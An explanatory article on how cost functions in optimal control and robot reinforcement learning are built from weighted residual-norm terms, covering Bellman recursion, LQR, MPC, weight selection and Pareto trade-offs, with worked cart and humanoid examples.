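# Composite Cost Functions in Optimal and Learned Control

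## What is being minimised in optimal control?

Optimal control is the mathematics of steering a system over time at the lowest cost. An engineer models how the system responds to commands, defines a cost function that assigns a number to any stretch of behaviour, and looks for the commands that minimise that number. Tedrake (2024) writes in *Underactuated Robotics* that early uses in robotics were narrow, such as finding the fastest path for a pick-and-place factory arm, and that the method spread because the same tools can express almost any task.

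The cost minimised in optimal control usually combines several objectives. A designer of a walking robot may want it to reach a target, stay upright and avoid straining its motors, so she writes a cost for each requirement, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up. The controller then minimises the sum. Whether the robot does what she wanted depends on how well the sum represents her aims.

### The parts of the problem

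Tedrake's standard example is a brick of unit mass on a frictionless surface, which a controller must bring to rest at a marked point. The *state*, x, consists of the variables that describe the system at a given moment, here the brick's position and velocity. The *input*, u, is the action the controller applies, here a horizontal push. The *dynamics* are the rule f that gives the next state from the current state and input, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)). A *policy* is a rule that gives an input for every state.

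The cost comes in two parts. At every time step the controller pays a *running cost* c(x, u), which depends on the current state and input. If the task has a fixed length of T steps, its *horizon*, the controller may also pay a *terminal cost* h once, on the final state. The total cost of a run is then

J = c(x(0), u(0)) + c(x(1), u(1)) + … + c(x(T−1), u(T−1)) + h(x(T)).

A terminal cost penalises missing the target but does not require the system to reach it. If reaching the target would add more running cost than the terminal penalty it avoids, the optimal trajectory misses the target.

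Two costs that seem to encode the same goal can produce different behaviour. Suppose the push on the brick cannot exceed one unit in either direction. If the cost is 1 for every moment away from the target, the best policy minimises arrival time by pushing as hard as possible towards the target and then braking as hard as possible. If the cost is the squared distance from the target state, the brick gets ever closer to the target but never quite reaches it. Tedrake adds that without the limit neither problem has a sensible answer, because the best policy would use infinite force. Apart from a hard limit, the usual remedy is to add a cost on the squared input, which makes the running cost a sum of two terms.

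So there are two additions in play, and it helps to keep them apart. Howell, Gileadi and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Sampling*, who built a widely applicable planning tool on the physics simulator MuJoCo, write them as separate equations. One adds the running cost over time steps. The other builds the running cost itself, as a weighted sum over requirements:

c(x, u) = w₁c₁(x, u) + w₂c₂(x, u) + … + wₘcₘ(x, u).

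Each cᵢ is a *cost term*, typically a measure of the size of some quantity that is small when the requirement is met, and each wᵢ is a non-negative *weight*. Because the cost is summed over time, a hard push now may be worthwhile if it saves many steps of error later. Because it is also summed over requirements, doing worse on one can be offset by doing better on another, at a rate set by the weights. For any single run, the two sums can be taken in either order, so one can total each term over the whole run and then weight the totals, which makes it easy to see where a controller's cost comes from.

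### Why it matters that costs add over time

Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, stacks the inputs of all T steps into one vector, so planning with m inputs per step becomes a search over mT numbers. Searching that space blindly is hopeless, because ten possible pushes at each of twenty steps give 10²⁰ plans for the brick.

Richard Bellman found the way round this in the 1950s and called it dynamic programming. Let V(x, t) be the lowest total cost that any policy can still achieve from state x at time t. This is the *value function* of the best policy. At the end only the terminal cost remains, and every earlier value follows from the one after it:

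V(x, T) = h(x)

V(x, t) = the minimum over u of [ c(x, u) + V(f(x, u), t+1) ].

The computation starts at the last step and works backwards. At each state, it adds the immediate cost of each available input to the value of the state that input leads to, and records the input with the lowest total. If a thousand states describe the brick well enough, twenty steps with ten possible pushes at each step require 20 × 1,000 × 10 = 200,000 of these sums. The result is the best input for every state at every time, rather than a plan from one starting point.

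The split is valid because the cost is additive. No later input can change the costs already incurred, and future costs depend on the past only through the current state. The controller can therefore disregard the path that led to the current state. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Programming*, the value function represents everything the controller needs about the future.

If the cost instead depended on the gap between the largest and smallest push of the whole run, the best push now would depend on earlier pushes as well as the current position and velocity. An engineer can fix this by adding the largest and smallest push so far to the state, but this makes the problem bigger. Hard limits are easier to include. In *Dynamic Programming*, Boedecker and Diehl give forbidden combinations of state and input an infinite cost, which leaves the recursion unchanged.

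The main obstacle is the size of the state space. A grid with ten values per variable covers the brick's two state variables with 100 cells. The simulated humanoid that Howell and colleagues use has 27 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), each with a position and a velocity, so the same grid would need about 10⁵⁴ cells.

Many tasks, such as keeping a robot balanced, also have no natural end. Over an infinite horizon, the value function no longer depends on time and satisfies V(x) = minimum over u of [ c(x, u) + V(f(x, u)) ]. But policies can only be compared meaningfully if the infinite sum of costs stays finite. Tedrake gives two usual ways to ensure this: a goal where the robot can stay at zero cost, or a discount that shrinks later costs towards zero.

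Discounting changes the task and can make it optimal never to reach the goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi et al., 2026) shows this with a row of six positions, numbered 0 to 5. The robot starts at 0, the goal is 5, and a move left or right from position x costs x + 1. Without discounting, walking to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 and nothing afterwards, while pushing against the wall at position 0 costs 1 per step for ever. If the cost of each successive step is multiplied by a further factor of 0.9, pushing against the wall costs 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total and walking to the goal costs about 11.4, so the optimal policy stays at the start.

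### A worked example

One system is small enough to solve by hand and still has the tension between requirements that larger ones have. A cart on a track stands at distance x from its target, and at each step the controller moves it by u:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), with running cost q x² + r u² and an infinite horizon.

The cost function weights distance from the target by q and effort by r, where both weights are positive. In *A Simple Optimal Control Sequence in Terms of Fibonacci Numbers*, McCausland studied the same system with a quadratic cost.

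The shape of the value function follows from scaling. If the cart starts twice as far away and every input doubles, every position doubles too and every cost is four times as large. The lowest total cost must therefore be proportional to x², so V(x) = P x² for some number P. Bellman's equation becomes

P x² = the minimum over u of [ q x² + r u² + P (x + u)² ].

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives 2ru + 2P(x + u) = 0, and hence

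u = −K x, with K = P/(r + P).

The best policy removes a fixed fraction K of the remaining distance at each step. Putting this input back into the equation and dividing by x² leaves P = q + rP/(r + P), which rearranges to P² − qP − qr = 0. A total of non-negative costs cannot be negative, so the positive root is the right one:

P = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2.

For q = r = 1 this gives P = 1.618, the golden ratio, and K = 0.618. A cart that starts at x = 10 moves to 3.82, then to 1.46, then to 0.56, and its total cost is 1.618 × 100 = 161.8. Totalling the two terms separately shows what the optimum balances:

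| Fraction of distance removed per step | Distance term, total | Effort term, total | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no movement) | infinite | 0 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 133.3 | 33.3 | 166.7 |
| 0.618 (optimal) | 117.1 | 44.7 | 161.8 |
| 1 (one jump) | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The jump is best for distance and standing still is best for effort. The optimal policy is best for neither, and it is optimal only for this pair of weights.

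With a finite horizon and no terminal cost, Bellman's recursion runs backwards from P = 0 and gives P = 1, 3/2, 8/5 and 21/13, which are ratios of Fibonacci numbers. The corresponding fractions K are 0, 1/2, 3/5 and 8/13. With one step left the cart does not move, because effort would add to the cost and the cart's final position is not penalised. With four steps left K is 0.615, within half a per cent of its infinite-horizon value.

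### What three methods do with a cost

The *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR) is the cart example with more variables. The dynamics are linear, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), and the running cost is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the designer chooses the matrices Q and R to weight the state and the input. The same scaling argument applies, so the value function is quadratic, xᵀPx, and the best input is a fixed linear function of the state. The matrix P solves the algebraic Riccati equation, of which P = q + rP/(r + P) is the one-variable case. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* that along the optimal path the value falls at each step by exactly the running cost. This makes the value function a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling towards zero at the target and so certifies that the system is stable. One calculation therefore gives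 both the optimal policy and a proof of stability. However, few robots are linear over their whole range of motion, and contact with the ground breaks the assumption outright.

*Model predictive control* (MPC) plans only from the current state, rather than finding the best input for every state. The controller measures the current state, uses a model of the dynamics to plan a short sequence of inputs with a low total cost, applies the start of the plan, then measures and plans again. Howell and colleagues date the idea to the late 1960s and its first publication to 1978, and list chemical plants, autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots among its uses. They start each round of planning from the previous plan, so the optimiser only has to improve it a little before the next input is due.

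Truncating the horizon leaves out later costs, which can severely degrade control of the cart. An MPC controller that minimises only one running cost never moves the cart. With two running costs, it removes half the remaining distance at each step. If the one-step controller also includes a terminal cost of 1.618x² on the next state, it removes 0.618 of the distance, which is the infinite-horizon optimum. The terminal cost accounts for the costs beyond the horizon. For this reason, *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines MPC by both a truncated rolling horizon and a terminal cost that approximates the value function.

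*Reinforcement learning* is, in Tedrake's phrase, "the machine learning name for optimal control". *Optimal and Learning Control for Autonomous Robots* (2017) matches its "agent" to the controller, its "environment" to the system and its "action" to the input. Reinforcement learning also maximises *reward* where control engineers minimise cost. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed, so the cart's reward at each step is −(q x² + r u²), and the best total from x = 10 is −161.8. Georgiev and colleagues prove that the reversal leaves the best policies unchanged whenever the total is a linear function of the step-by-step costs, which covers plain, discounted and average totals. They still prefer costs because a cost usually stands for time, energy or money, while thinking in rewards can lead designers to invent incentives until the robot behaves as they want.

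Reinforcement learning differs in practice because the learner usually has no formula for the dynamics. Instead, it tries inputs, observes the resulting state and cost, and adjusts. Q-learning, a basic algorithm, stores for each state and input an estimate of the total cost of applying that input now and acting optimally afterwards. After each trial, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the observed cost plus the lowest estimate at the next state. This applies Bellman's recursion to one experience at a time. Other algorithms adjust a policy directly, and for robots the policy is usually a neural network.

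Learning by trial and error takes many attempts. On one small grid problem with no randomness, Georgiev and colleagues compared Q-learning with a program that first explored the whole grid and then ran a standard shortest-path algorithm on the resulting map. The program found the optimal cost from every state about 250 times faster than Q-learning and with 46.5 times fewer actions. Planning does best when a program can map the grid completely, but a humanoid's grid has 10⁵⁴ cells, too many to map.

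## How is a total cost assembled from separate terms?

Robotics software commonly builds each term of the weighted running cost from two parts. Howell and colleagues write the term as

cᵢ(x, u) = nᵢ(rᵢ(x, u)),

where rᵢ, the *residual*, is the quantity that should be small and nᵢ, the *norm*, measures its size. The running cost is then the sum of wᵢnᵢ(rᵢ(x, u)) over all the terms.

For a humanoid that should stand, one residual is the height of the head above the feet minus a target height. If the target is 1.4 metres and the head is 1.1 metres above the feet, the residual is −0.3 metres. Other residuals come from forces, such as the push of the ground on a foot. Each residual has a sign and a unit and may have several components, so residuals cannot simply be added together.

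The norm turns the residual into a single non-negative number that is lowest when the residual is zero. Engineers use the term loosely, since several of these functions are not mathematical norms. For each requirement, the designer separately chooses the residual, which defines what to measure, the norm, which sets how steeply the penalty grows with the error, and the weight, which sets how much the requirement matters.

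### How steeply the penalty grows

The most familiar norm is the quadratic, n(r) = r², which the linear-quadratic regulator uses. In 2012 Tassa, Erez and Todorov, in *Synthesis and Stabilization of Complex Behaviors through Online Trajectory Optimization*, began with quadratic terms for a simulated humanoid but came to prefer a "smooth absolute value" for most terms on the state:

n(r) = √(r² + α²) − α.

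The constant α sets where the function changes shape. When |r| is much smaller than α, the function is close to r²/(2α), a bowl. When |r| is much larger than α, the function is close to |r| − α, a straight line. The table compares the two norms for α = 0.1. The slope is the rate at which the cost falls as the error shrinks.

| Error r | Quadratic cost | Quadratic slope | Smooth absolute cost | Smooth absolute slope |
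|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.041 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.905 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 9.90 | 1.00 |

One error of 10 adds as much to the total cost as a hundred errors of 1 under the quadratic norm, but only as much as eleven under the smooth absolute value. The quadratic norm therefore favours accepting many moderate errors to shrink one outlier, and the smooth absolute value largely removes that incentive. The smooth absolute value also penalises very small errors more strongly, with a slope about five times the quadratic's at an error of 0.01.

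Tassa and his co-authors give two reasons for liking the straight part. One is that it produces the same behaviour at different distances from a target. Suppose the cart from the previous section plans five steps ahead, with weights of 1 and no terminal cost. Under the squared distance, its first move covers 0.618 of the way to the target, which is 6.2 from a start at 10 and 61.8 from a start at 100. If the running cost is |x| + u² instead, moving one unit closer lowers the cost by 1 at each of the four later steps, wherever the cart is. The best first push therefore has a marginal effort, 2u, of 4, and the cart moves 2 from either start. A walking robot with this kind of cost can keep a steady gait instead of lunging at distant targets.

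The other reason is that the straight part preserves units. If one term measures distance from a target and another measures torso height, both in metres, then both costs grow in proportion to metres, so sensible weights are easier to find.

Inputs pose a different difficulty because motors have limits. A cost that became infinite at the limit would keep the input within it, but an optimiser often evaluates inputs beyond the limit, gets an infinite or undefined total and wastes a round of planning. Tassa and colleagues instead use α²(cosh(u/α) − 1), which rises exponentially but stays finite. With α = 0.3, this term is 1.17 for an input of 1 and 35.3 for an input of 2, whereas the ordinary quadratic u²/2 gives 0.5 and 2.

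### Why the form suits optimisers

Many planners improve a plan by following the slope of the cost. The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, and the chain rule splits each one into simple factors:

∂c/∂x = the sum over i of wᵢ · (∂nᵢ/∂r) · (∂rᵢ/∂x).

The derivative of the norm is a short formula, but the derivative of the residual is harder to work out. The height of a humanoid's head, for example, depends on every joint below it. The planner in *An integrated system for real-time Model Predictive Control of humanoid robots* (Erez, Lowrey and colleagues, 2013) already changed each state and input variable slightly in turn and reran a simulation step to measure how the dynamics responded. Recording the residuals during the same runs gave their derivatives with almost no extra computation. A designer can therefore use any smooth quantity that the simulator calculates, without working out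 its derivative by hand.

Faster planners also need the curvature of the cost, which indicates how far to step. For a term with a one-number residual that depends on one variable, the curvature is

w · [ n″(r) · (r′)² + n′(r) · r″ ].

The *Gauss-Newton approximation* keeps only the first part, which requires just the first derivative of the residual, and the planner already has that. The contributions of separate terms again add together.

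A small example shows what the approximation loses. An arm of length 1 is raised by an angle θ, so its tip is at height sin θ, and the target height is 0.5. The residual is sin θ − 0.5, the norm is quadratic, and the solution is 30 degrees. At 35 degrees the exact curvature is 1.26 and the Gauss-Newton value is 1.34. At 80 degrees they are −0.89 and 0.06. The approximation is good near the solution because the dropped part shrinks with the residual. It is poor far away, but with a bowl-shaped norm it is never negative, so a step based on it points downhill. A plain Newton step from 80 degrees would go uphill because the exact curvature there is negative. The Gauss-Newton step from 80 degrees is far too long, which is one reason planners also try shortened versions of each step and keep the best.

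The curvature that Gauss-Newton omits can matter a good deal when a problem needs a precise solution. In *Robust Rigid Body Assembly via Contact-Implicit Optimal Control with Exact Second-Order Derivatives*, Dietz, Albrecht and colleagues (2026) planned how a robot should fit a peg into a tight hole. Their cost consisted of weighted squares of speed and of the final error in position and orientation, a form ideally suited to Gauss-Newton. Yet exact second derivatives made the solver converge five times faster at a loose tolerance, and three of five Gauss-Newton runs failed at the solver's default tolerance. The comparison covers only one peg and five starting orientations. Gauss-Newton performed worst when the simulated contacts were nearly as abrupt as real ones, so the result may not carry over to smoother tasks.

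In real-time control, Howell and colleagues argue that an MPC planner should usually take only one optimisation step before measuring the state again, because by then the old problem is out of date. This approach also works outside simulation. *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo* (2025) uses the same residual-norm-weight cost, with exact slopes and approximate curvature, to control real robots.

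Some planners need no derivatives. Predictive Sampling, the simplest planner that Howell and colleagues offer, adds random noise to the current plan, simulates ten candidates including the original, and keeps the one with the lowest cost.

### Six terms for a standing humanoid

Howell and colleagues publish the full cost for their simulated humanoid, whose task is to stand:

| Residual | Norm | Weight |
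|---|---|---|
| Lateral position of the centre of mass, relative to the average of the feet | Hyperbolic cosine | 100 |
| Lateral position of the torso, relative to the centre of mass | Smooth absolute value | 1 |
| Height of the head above the feet, minus the target height | Smooth absolute value | 100 |
| Lateral velocity of the centre of mass | Smooth absolute value | 10 |
| Joint velocities | Quadratic | 0.01 |
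| Control effort | Quadratic | 0.025 |

The first two terms keep the body stacked above the feet, and the steep norm on the first penalizes a large lean heavily. The third term rewards height, the fourth rewards stillness, and the last two discourage thrashing. The humanoid gets up when it starts on the floor and after a push knocks it down. The planner finds these movements because they lower the sum, even though no term describes how to get up.

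The largest weight is 10,000 times the smallest, but that ratio does not measure the relative importance of the requirements, because the residuals have different units and sizes. A head 20 centimetres too low adds a little under 20 to the cost. If all 21 joints turn at 1 radian per second and the quadratic norm is a plain sum of squares, the joint-velocity term adds 0.21. At 10 radians per second it adds 21, so it can outweigh the height error during fast motion despite its tiny weight.

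The exact choice of terms and weights may matter less than the table suggests. Tassa and colleagues had made an earlier humanoid get up using four terms on the state: balance over the feet, torso alignment, torso height and horizontal velocity. They called their parameter choices "fairly arbitrary" and reported that other combinations of terms also worked. They did not measure how much these choices could vary before the method failed, and other tasks need more careful tuning of the weights.

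### A transformation after the sum

The software of Howell and colleagues can also reshape the weighted sum before the planner uses it. If l is the sum of the terms at one time step, the running cost becomes

c = (e^(R·l) − 1)/R,

where the designer chooses R. At the default, R = 0, the formula reduces to c = l. A positive R makes the cost grow faster than l, which Howell and colleagues call risk-averse. A negative R makes it level off below −1/R, which they call risk-seeking.

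For any R other than zero, the terms no longer add. Suppose one term contributes 1 and another contributes 2. With R = 0.5, the transformed costs are 1.30 for the first alone and 3.44 for the second alone, which sum to 4.73. The transformed cost of both together is 6.96, and the excess is R times the product of the two separate costs. With this R, failing two requirements at once is therefore worse than failing each at a different time. With R = −1, the transformed cost of both together is 0.95, less than the separate costs' sum of 1.50.

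Within a single time step, the transformation does not change which outcome is best, since a lower l always gives a lower c. It also multiplies the slope of every term by the same factor, so the rate of exchange between requirements stays the same. However, it changes how time steps trade off against each other. Suppose one two-step run has sums of 2 and 2, and another has sums of 0 and 3.5. At R = 0, the uneven run has the lower total cost, 3.5 compared with 4. At R = 0.5, the even run has the lower total, 6.9 compared with 9.5, because the step with a sum of 3.5 now has a very high cost.

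The transformed costs still add over time, so Bellman's recursion still works. But totalling each term over the run and taking the weighted sum of those totals no longer gives the cost that the planner minimised.

Negative values of R also link the cost to reinforcement learning. With R = −1 and a single quadratic term of weight 1, the cost is 1 − e^(−r²), which resembles the bounded rewards common in that field. At an error of 3 the cost is 0.9999, so moving slightly closer barely reduces it. Howell and colleagues suggest that such rewards are risk-seeking but do not pursue the idea.

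### One robot with a menu of costs

The DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge required teams to make a simulated Atlas humanoid drive a car, cross varied terrain and handle objects. Erez and colleagues used one MPC planner for every behaviour and changed only the cost function. A human operator chose behaviours from a menu of ready-made cost functions. The planner looked half a second ahead and produced a new control law about every 30 milliseconds.

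The costs on the menu shared most of their terms. Every behaviour included four quadratic base terms, which penalised joint torques, joint velocities, rotation of the pelvis and acceleration of the head. Standing added terms for:

- keeping the centre of mass over the line between the feet;
- facing the pelvis, torso and feet the same way;
- keeping the torso and feet upright;
- holding the upper torso at a height of 1.2 metres.

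To avoid writing each behaviour from scratch, the team reused terms from earlier ones. Stepping on the spot kept the standing terms but replaced balance on two feet with balance on one. It added terms for holding the free foot 10 centimetres above the other and for turning towards a direction set by the operator. Walking kept all these terms except the foot-height term, which it replaced with the distance between the free foot and a target position.

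The operator could also change the weights while the robot moved. Each cost contained optional terms with a weight of zero, such as terms for turning the body to face an object or moving a hand to a target. Raising a weight switched the term on, and the robot often did more than the term specified. Switching on the facing term in the standing cost made the robot turn its whole body on the spot. Switching on the hand term made it take a step when the object was out of reach, although no term specified stepping.

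Other changes happened automatically. Walking cycled through four costs: right step, right stance, left step and left stance. A cost could have exit conditions, which compared the norm of a residual with a threshold. The program checked these conditions before each round of planning and loaded the next cost when a value fell below its threshold. When it switched from a stance to a step, it also moved the target for the free foot. All the walking costs also had an exit to standing, used when the robot came close to its destination. An abrupt change of cost could jolt the inputs, but Erez and colleagues found that it did not upset the robot's overall stability. But the planner optimised the current cost over the whole half-second, even if a switch was due sooner, so its plans could not account for the next cost.

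In *A Unified MPC Framework for Whole-Body Dynamic Locomotion and Manipulation*, Sleiman, Farshidian and colleagues (2021) used one cost formula for a four-legged robot with an arm. The formula has three groups of terms, for the hand, the robot's own state and the object it handles, and a factor of 0 or 1 turns each group off or on. To open a heavy door, they turned the hand group off and the other two on, so that the cost specified the angle of the door and the planner computed the forces and motion.

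In principle, optimal control needs only a simple goal. Erez and colleagues explain their use of many costs as a trade-off between the planning horizon and the detail of the cost. At one extreme, a cost that penalises every state equally except for a few goal states requires a long horizon and an exhaustive search to find the goal. At the other extreme, the cost is the true value function, and a planner can act optimally by looking one step ahead, as the cart did with a terminal cost of 1.618x². Designers work between these extremes, and the shorter the horizon the computer can handle, the more guidance the cost has to supply.

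Getting up from a fall shows the trade-off. With the short horizon, the robot would try to spring straight up from the ground, a movement that could fail and damage it. The team therefore wrote a sequence of four costs, for going onto all fours, kneeling, crouching and standing. Climbing into the car required six costs. The 2012 humanoid got up under a single cost with the same half-second horizon, but the planning ran seven times slower than real time, and acrobatic recoveries were acceptable in that simulation.

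A cost can also be too detailed, a problem Erez and colleagues call overfitting. A cost tailored to walking on flat ground may worsen the robot's performance on uneven ground, because it specifies movements that the planner should be free to change. They still considered the approach much quicker than designing control laws directly, and reported that three people wrote and tuned all the costs in about three weeks. They did not test the two approaches against each other, and their evidence is a demonstration on some of the contest's tasks.

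### Terms as a software convention

Bellman's recursion requires costs to add over time, but the running cost itself doesn't have to be a sum of terms for separate requirements. Splitting it that way is mainly a convention, which persists because programmers can write, test and reuse each term separately.

*The Control Toolbox* (Giftthaler, Neunert and colleagues, 2018) presents an open-source library based on this convention. Each term is a piece of code that returns one number for a given time, state and input. The user assigns terms to the running or the terminal cost, and the library adds up their values and derivatives. Users can store weights in a text file and change them without rewriting the program. A term can also be active only at certain times, for example to make a robot pass through a waypoint. The library does not add constraints together, because slack in one could then hide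 a violation of another. It stacks them in a list, each with its own upper and lower bound.

Cost terms can take a wider range of shapes when the planner does not need derivatives. *STORM* (Bhardwaj, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2021) controlled a real robot arm by sampling many input sequences, 125 times a second. Several of its terms are one-sided. The joint-limit term is zero until a joint enters the outer tenth of its range at either end, and another term penalises only speeds from which the arm could not brake within the planning horizon. For collisions with surrounding objects, a neural network takes depth-camera data and returns 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. A sampling planner can use this term because it only compares total costs, whereas a planner that follows slopes cannot, because the term's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump.

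In one test, a person held a ball between thin walls where the arm could not reach it safely. The arm came as close as it could and stopped. Bhardwaj and colleagues say the arm prioritized avoiding collisions, but in a weighted sum that priority depends on the size of the collision weight and does not guarantee that the arm will avoid them.

The convention is still standard in 2026, for learned controllers as well as planners. *mjlab* (2026), a framework for training robots in simulation, follows the earlier Isaac Lab in letting users register reward terms, which the software weights and adds. It also multiplies each term by the length of the control time step, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 over a second, whether the controller runs at 50 or 100 steps per second. Without that factor, the same behaviour would total 50 at the slower rate and 100 at the faster one. If a calculation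 produces an invalid number, the software reports which term was responsible.

Simple costs are still in use. *Smooth Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2026) tests its planner on swinging up a pole and reversing a truck, with plain quadratic running and terminal costs. More of the recent change has been in how the terms and weights are chosen. *Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Tuning of Torque-Level Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) and *PRISM* (2026) keep hand-written terms and search for the weights automatically, while *SUN* (2026) has a language model choose the weights of fixed terms. In *HARBOR* (2026), a software agent also writes the terms, and may multiply them instead of adding them. If one term in a product is zero, the whole product is zero, so good performance on one requirement cannot make up for complete failure on another.

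## What do the weights do, and how are they chosen?

In the cart example, the best policy removes a fraction K of the remaining distance at each step. K depends on q, the weight on squared distance, and r, the weight on squared effort. The table gives K for four pairs of weights, along with the unweighted total of each term when the cart starts at 10.

| q | r | K | Squared distance, total | Squared effort, total |
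|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.390 | 159.1 | 24.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.618 | 117.1 | 44.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.618 | 117.1 | 44.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.828 | 103.0 | 70.7 |

Raising both weights from 1 to 4 leaves the policy unchanged, because it multiplies the cost of every possible run by four and so keeps the runs in the same order of cost. Only the ratio q/r affects behaviour. A sum of m terms therefore has m − 1 independent weight ratios, provided that any terminal cost is scaled too. In the exponential transformation of Howell and colleagues, however, doubling every weight has the same effect on behaviour as doubling the risk parameter R.

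The ratio q/r sets how much extra squared effort the controller will use to reduce squared distance by one unit. With q = 4 and r = 1, it will use up to four units. With q = 1 and r = 4, it will use at most a quarter of a unit. Each further unit of reduction takes more effort than the last. Raising K from 0.390 to 0.618 reduces squared distance by 42 units and adds 20 units of squared effort, while raising it further to 0.828 reduces squared distance by only 14 more units and adds another 26 units of squared effort.

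Sometimes the weights are real prices. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mine that yields several minerals, where the weight on each mineral is its price per kilo. If prices change daily, the operator can compute in advance a set of policies that includes a best one for every possible combination of prices. A robot's tracking error and motor torque have no market prices, so the designer has to choose how to weight them against each other.

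### Weights and units

The size of a weight means little without the units of the quantity it multiplies. *Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Tuning of Torque-Level Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* reports default weights of 100,000 on squared position error and 0.01 on squared torque for a UR10e robot arm. If the units are metres and newton-metres, an error of 1 millimetre adds 0.1 to the cost, the same as a torque of about 3.2 newton-metres. With position in millimetres, the same behaviour would need a position weight of 0.1, and the ratio of the two weights would drop from ten million to ten.

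The weights here set the trade-off between squared quantities, so the effect of removing a millimetre of error depends on the size of the error. Reducing an error from 10 millimetres to 9 lowers the cost function 19 times as much as reducing it from 1 to 0.

Software can make the weights unitless by scaling the errors. The cost function in MathWorks' *QP Optimization Problem for Linear MPC*, the documentation for a widely used control toolbox, divides each error by a scale factor in the same units. It also multiplies the error by the weight before squaring, so doubling a weight quadruples the term. A designer who copies weights from one program to another has to check for such conventions. The toolbox supplies default weights, but MathWorks warns that users will usually need to adjust them.

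### Bryson's rule

A common starting point is Bryson's rule, which *Modeling and Simulation of an Active Car Suspension* (2025) applies to a linear-quadratic regulator. *Modeling and Simulation of an Active Car Suspension* gives it as

weight on xᵢ² = 1 / (largest acceptable xᵢ)², weight on uⱼ² = 1 / (largest acceptable uⱼ)².

Each term then equals 1 when its quantity reaches the largest acceptable value, whatever the units. Suppose the cart should stay within 10 of its target and the push should not exceed 5. The rule gives q = 1/100 and r = 1/25, a ratio of 1 to 4, so K is 0.390. From a distance of 10, the first push is 3.9, which is within the limit. From a distance of 20, it is 7.8, which exceeds the limit, because the rule only sets the weights and does not enforce the limits used to choose them.

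The rule also treats every quantity at its limit as equally bad, which may not be what the designer wants. Fici and Ducard (2026), in *Implicit Predecessor-Based Region of Attraction Estimation and Robust Invariance Analysis*, used it for a real two-wheeled balancing robot and then multiplied each weight by a further factor:

| Quantity | Largest acceptable value | Extra factor | Extra factor relative to voltage |
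|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel position | 0.1 m | 10 | 0.04 |
| Wheel speed | 0.2 m/s | 5 | 0.02 |
| Tilt | 10° | 50 | 0.2 |
| Tilt rate | 90°/s | 0.1 | 0.0004 |
| Motor voltage | 2.5 V | 250 | 1 |

Under the plain rule, a tilt of 10 degrees adds as much to the cost as 2.5 volts. After the adjustment, 2.5 volts adds five times as much as the tilt. Fici and Ducard multiplied the weight on tilt by 50, but it still fell relative to the weight on voltage. They say they made the changes to prioritise some states and to balance performance against effort. They do not explain how they chose the five factors, the largest of which is 2,500 times the smallest. The rule accounted for the different units, but they had to set most of the priorities themselves.

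It also does not account for how long each deviation lasts, which depends on the dynamics. A quantity that stays near its limit for a whole run adds far more to the total cost than one that touches its limit once.

A physical model can sometimes help set the weights. *FPGA-based LQG controller and hardware-in-the-loop simulator implementation for nanomechanical systems* (2026) derives default weights from the model of the device, but the user can still set the input weight freely.

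### What a weighted sum can miss

One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every term and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the *Pareto front*, the set of trade-offs worth considering. If all the weights are positive, the policy with the lowest weighted sum is on the front, since any policy that dominated it would have a lower sum.

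For the cart, the reverse also holds. Its two totals are convex functions of the pushes, so the front is a smooth curve that bulges towards the origin, and varying the ratio q/r gives every point on it. Some other problems have points on the front that no choice of weights gives.

Suppose a robot has three options, costing (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0) on two terms. None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. With weight w on the first term and 1 − w on the second, the weighted sums are 10(1 − w), 6 and 10w. The middle option beats the first only if w is below 0.4 and beats the last only if w is above 0.6, so no value of w selects it.

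The choice is also unstable when the weights are nearly equal. The option (10, 0) has the lowest sum, 4.9, at w = 0.49, but (0, 10) has the lowest sum at w = 0.51. A designer who sees the robot switch between these extremes cannot get a compromise by adjusting the weights more finely.

Roijers and colleagues describe the same problem at the mine. One site yields only the first mineral, another only the second, and a third yields both but in smaller amounts. The owner may prefer the third site because it serves both groups of clients, yet there may be no pair of prices that makes it the best choice. In that case, the owner is not valuing the minerals by a weighted sum.

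The choice of norm affects which compromises the weights can select, and a steeper norm can make the middle option one of them. If the numbers 0, 6 and 10 are residuals in a single-step task, squaring them gives (0, 100), (36, 36) and (100, 0), and the middle option has the lowest weighted sum for any w between 0.36 and 0.64.

Another remedy is to minimise the largest weighted term instead of the sum. With equal weights, this selects (6, 6) because its larger cost is 6 rather than 10. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) recommends a method of this kind, Tchebycheff scalarisation, because it can reach every point on the front with suitable weights.

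The drawback is that the largest of several totals is not a sum of per-step costs, so Bellman's recursion no longer applies directly. Roijers and colleagues illustrate this with rewards instead of costs, for a designer who wants to maximize the smaller of two totals. The last decision adds either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If the totals so far are (3, 3), the better choice is (4, 4), which makes the smaller total 7 rather than 3. If they are (5, 0), the better choice is (0, 5), which makes it 5 rather than 4. The controller therefore has to keep its past rewards in the state.

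### Randomising between extremes

Randomizing is a good reply to the three-option example. A robot that tosses a fair coin before each run to pick one of the extremes averages (5, 5), which is better than (6, 6) on both terms. Varying the odds when mixing any two policies gives every average on the straight line between them, so the set of achievable averages is convex.

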